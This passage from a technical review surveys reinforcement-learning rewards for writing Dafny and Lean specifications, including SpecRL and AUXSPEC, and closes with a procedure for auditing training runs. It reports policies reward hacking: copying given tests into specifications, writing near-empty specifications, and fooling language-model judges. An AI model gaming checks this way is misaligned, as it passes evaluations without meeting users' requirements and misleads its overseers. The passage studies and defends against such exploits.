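
*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task, adding a specification to existing Dafny code, but replaces the reference with tests so that the reward keeps rising as a specification gets stronger. For each program, a language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the model then proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs. An accurate specification should reject these outputs because the program never produces them.

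Their example is a method that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. It comes with four wrong outputs: 14, 100 and 3 for the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. A specification that requires a non-empty array and a result no smaller than any element rejects only the 3. It accepts 14 and 100 because both are large enough, and 99 because it doesn't cover empty arrays. A second specification drops the precondition and adds that, for a non-empty array, the result must be one of the elements. It rejects all the wrong outputs except 99.

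The reward has four parts, and a specification must pass each stage to reach the next:

r = 0.05 (readable Dafny) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected).

Huang and colleagues also set the reward to zero if the policy changes the code, uses an `assume` statement, or writes an empty specification such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. They added the last rule because an empty specification that verifies would otherwise earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns only 0.20.

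The rule does not remove this incentive entirely. A nearly empty specification that doesn't match the rule still gets a reward of about 0.50. A full specification gets 1.00 if it verifies and 0.20 if it doesn't, so it has the higher expected reward only if it verifies more than 37.5% of the time. On hard programs, the policy's verification rate may be far lower. The 7B model trained with SpecRL verified only 10.4% of the programs in DafnyComp-Spec, the main test set, on the first try.

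Even so, the test-based reward did better there than a reward modelled on Re:Form's. Starting from the same 7B model, the policy trained with SpecRL rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, compared with 17.6% for the Re:Form-style policy and 18.2% before reinforcement learning. Dafny could also prove that 5.9% of SpecRL's specifications were at least as strong as the reference, compared with 3.0% for the Re:Form-style policy, though these rates are low.

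The `findItem` method, which reports whether any item in a list has a given name, shows how the two rewards differ. The reference specification requires only that a matching item exists if the method returns `true`, so a method that always returned `false` would satisfy it. This reference rejects two of eight wrong outputs. The Re:Form-style policy added that the answer must be `true` if the *first* item matches. The resulting specification was already stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, although it rejects only five of the eight. Under SpecRL, a still stronger specification could earn more reward, and its policy wrote the complete condition, which rejects all eight.

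Huang and colleagues also tested a 1.5B model with parts of the reward removed. Removing the part based on wrong outputs lowered the share of them rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the credit for verifying raised that share to 29.4%, but the policy verified fewer programs than it had before reinforcement learning. Without that credit, the policy was free to write demanding specifications that the code doesn't meet, and it exploited the tests as Re:Form's first version had exploited the verifier.

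The rejection figures include specifications that do not verify. The full 1.5B policy verified only 4.4% of the programs, so it could not have reached 22.2% on verified specifications alone. Each program has only about 12 wrong outputs, so a weak specification can still reject them all.

A larger limitation is that the measure treats the program's outputs as correct, so a specification that copies a bug in the code gets the highest score. Huang and colleagues say that their measure is relative to the program and doesn't infer an intent that the code lacks. SpecRL and Re:Form therefore can't show whether a policy learns to satisfy a check instead of the user's request.

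### When judges are part of the reward

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question because its policies start from a plain-language problem description. Each policy writes a precondition and a postcondition in Lean, along with an executable version of the postcondition. The reward combines tests with verdicts from language-model judges, all of which use DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests, like those of Agarwal and colleagues, include valid and invalid inputs and correct and wrong outputs.

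The reward depends on the first stage that an answer fails. The last column gives the share of specification attempts, including repairs, that ended at each stage while the 27B policy trained.

| First stage failed | Checked by | Reward | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| output format | program | 0 | 0.3% |
| compilation | Lean | 0.1 | 29.2% |
| tests | execution | 0.2 | 17.0% |
| given tests left unaltered | program | 0.1 | 1.0% |
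| states a condition, not an algorithm | judge | 0.1 | 7.7% |
| overall quality, including faithfulness | judge | 0.4 | 17.2% |
| none | | 1 | 24.7% |

Another 1.9% passed but received a reward of only 0.4, because they searched a constructed list of candidates instead of stating the condition directly. The remaining attempts, about 1%, broke other rules, most of which are meant to prevent shortcuts. A test counts only if it calls something the policy wrote, which excludes tests that would be true whatever the policy wrote. The reward is zero if the policy hard-codes the answers to the given tests, excludes a test value from the valid inputs, or returns a failed answer unchanged as a repair. Using a Lean command that skips a proof counts as a compilation failure.

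An answer that restates an algorithm earns less than one that fails its tests, even though it gets further through the checks. Wang and colleagues set its reward at 0.1 after recalculating the advantages of past attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, for example, ten might fail to compile, four fail a test and two restate an algorithm. If restating an algorithm earned 0.3, the group's mean reward would be 0.15 and those two attempts would score highest, so training would favour them. At 0.1, the mean is 0.125 and the two attempts fall below it. Partial credit for a shortcut does the most damage on hard problems, where no attempt earns more by giving a complete answer.

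About 51% of the 27B policy's attempts passed all the tests, and the judges rejected nearly half of those.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 9B policy without any judges, so passing the tests earned the full reward. The policy's prompt included the tests, and it learned to restate them as the specification. By the last ten of 150 training steps, 84.7% of its specifications earned the reward. The next table gives its first-try success rates on two benchmarks. AuXSpec-Test applies the full criteria, including the judges. Verina, a collection of 189 problems built by other researchers, compares each specification with a reference on test cases. Wang and colleagues ran Verina once with those cases hidden from the policy and once with them in the prompt.

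| Training step | AuXSpec-Test | Verina, tests hidden | Verina, tests in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.1% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 35.8% | 63.4% | 75.0% |
| 125 | 31.6% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
| 150 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 88.4% |

The run looked healthy at step 100, when the policy scored about as well on AuXSpec-Test as the policy with the full reward did at step 140. The exploit then became common. The share of specifications that restated an answer instead of a condition rose from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. An outside benchmark does not expose an exploit if the same shortcut works on it. Scores on Verina with the tests in the prompt kept rising throughout, because copying the tests works there too.

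The opposite experiment kept the judges and dropped the tests. It is the nearest published case of a policy trained to write program specifications mainly on a model's verdict. On Verina with tests hidden, the policy's specification score rose at every checkpoint, from 47.6% at step 25 to 69.0% at step 150, with no sign of collapse in that time. On AuXSpec-Test, it learned more slowly than the policy with the full reward, scoring 24.3% compared with 34.9% after about 4,100 training problems.

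The same policies also wrote code, and the judges alone were much too lenient on it. Between steps 41 and 50, the reward without tests accepted 49.7% of the programs, but only 26.0% met the full criteria on AuXSpec-Test at step 50. The reward with tests accepted 19.7% over the same steps. A judge cannot easily tell whether a program returns the right output just by reading it, the way it can compare a postcondition with a description.

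### What the full reward taught

Training with both tests and judges raised the 9B policy's score on AuXSpec-Test from 10.1% to 58.6%. The same judges helped set both the reward and this score, so part of the rise could come from fitting the judges. Verina is better evidence because it uses no judge. The policy's score there rose from 34.9% to 73.7% with tests hidden, so most of its improvement did not come from fitting the judges.

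Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that had passed every check and confirmed that 90 were correct. The other ten all had errors in the precondition. At 95% confidence, the true error rate among accepted specifications is between about 5% and 18%.

That figure alone cannot show whether training made the judges less reliable, but the same paper allows a comparison. To build AuXSpec-Test, Wang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K3, write solutions under the same tests and judges, with up to 18 rounds of repair. Kimi K3 had not been trained against these judges. Expert review then found errors in 21 of 300 accepted problems, or 7%. The difference between 7% and 10% is well within chance, so there is no clear sign that training produced many more specifications that the judges wrongly accept. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the review of the 300 problems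 also covered the code.

In nine of those 300 problems, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, much like the joint omissions in the previous section. Rewarding a model when the two versions agree would reinforce the misunderstanding.

Faulty tests can also make a specification depart from the requirement. While building the dataset, Wang and colleagues found five problems whose preconditions had accepted an input labelled invalid. The repair step narrowed each precondition to exclude the input, but four of the five inputs were valid, so four correct specifications became wrong.

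Revising a specification using the judges' feedback also optimizes against the judges, even after training ends. On 75 contest problems, the 27B policy produced an accepted specification for 61.3% of the problems with 16 independent attempts, and for 82.7% when it could instead revise a rejected answer up to 15 times using messages from the compiler and the judges. The same judges evaluated the final answer, so the extra acceptances may include both better specifications and ones that were merely revised until they passed.

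### Evidence from formalizing mathematics

Rewards based mostly on a judge's verdict on consistency are better documented in mathematics, where a model is trained to translate problems into formal statements. This task resembles writing a specification because a statement can compile and still omit a condition. But there is no program to run, so tests cannot serve as a second safeguard.

*FormaRL* (2025) rewards a statement if it compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the original problem. Removing one component of the reward led to severe reward hacking. With the full reward, manual review found no sign that the judge was approving too many statements.

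*ReForm* (2025), which is unrelated to the Dafny system *Re:Form*, trained its model against one critic and evaluated it with another. The second critic accepted slightly more statements than human reviewers found correct on miniF2F (87.7% against 86.1%) and slightly fewer on ProofNet (65.6% against 69.4%). These percentages match whole numbers of problems in the usual test sets (244 for miniF2F and 186 for ProofNet). If the reviewers read every statement, sampling error alone is about 4 points on miniF2F and 7 on ProofNet.

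This is moderately good evidence that the trained policy had not learned to deceive judges in general. It is weaker evidence about the critic used in training, which could have approved more than the second judge did. Close totals can also hide errors that cancel out. A judge that accepted 20 wrong statements and rejected 16 right ones would have a total only four too high. A result for one finished policy also does not show what would happen with longer training.

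Studies of other tasks give more reason for caution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large scoring model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a training run in which a policy's answers shrank to short, generic opening phrases. The judge marked these answers correct even though they contained no solution. Neither study involved specifications, and a compiler or verifier would reject such phrases. But the studies show that a judge can perform well on ordinary answers and fail on the answers a policy learns to produce in training.

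### Auditing a training run

Anyone who trains a policy against a critic should compare the critic's approval throughout training with a measure the policy cannot influence. The comparison needs an early baseline because the two measures will differ from the start.

1. **Fix a set of held-out problems before training.** Keep the users' own requirements and, where possible, tests with wrong outputs. Leave those tests out of the prompts.
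2. **At every saved checkpoint, record two rates on these problems.** One is the share of specifications that the training critic approves. The other is the share that pass the independent tests.
3. **Run a second judge that plays no part in the reward.** Its verdicts should not influence which checkpoint is kept either, or it becomes another target. Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out programs, and that kind of selection cannot reveal an exploit that the reward itself accepts.
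4. **Read a random sample by hand, early and late in training.** The reviewer should not know which checkpoint wrote each specification or what the critic decided.

A second judge will sometimes disagree with the first even on honest work, so the warning sign is disagreement that grows during training. When Wang and colleagues had two DeepSeek models assess the same 79 implementation plans, the models' overall verdicts agreed on 82% of them.

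For hand review, a sample of 200 gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way if 85% of the specifications are correct:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05.

The margin of error for the difference between two such samples is about 7 points, so reviews of this size can confirm a large decline but will miss a small one.

The gap between approval and correctness can also change for harmless reasons. Let C be the share of specifications that are correct, α the critic's false acceptance rate, here counting every wrong specification, and β its false rejection rate. The critic approves C(1 − β) + (1 − C)α, so

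gap = approval − C = (1 − C)α − Cβ.

Suppose the critic accepts 20% of wrong specifications (α) and rejects 10% of correct ones (β). If 30% of specifications are correct, the critic accepts 41%, a gap of 11 points. If training raises the correct share to 70%, the critic accepts 69% and the gap falls to −1, because there are fewer wrong specifications for it to accept. A policy that is learning to write more correct specifications should therefore narrow the gap.

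If approval rises and the gap widens, the critic's error rates must have changed. The policy may have learned to write correct specifications in a form that the critic accepts, which lowers β and is harmless. It may instead have learned to write a kind of wrong specification that the critic accepts, which raises α. Hand review distinguishes the two, because the accepted specifications are at least as good as before in the first case, while more of them are wrong in the second. The wrong ones often share a pattern, as the copied tests did in the run without judges.

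Once review confirms an exploit, further training against the same critic will usually make it more common. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the gap widened, change the reward so that it no longer favors the exploit, and repeat the audit on the new run. A rule that blocks one exploit may leave others, so it is worth measuring the gap again at step 150 even if it was narrow at step 100.
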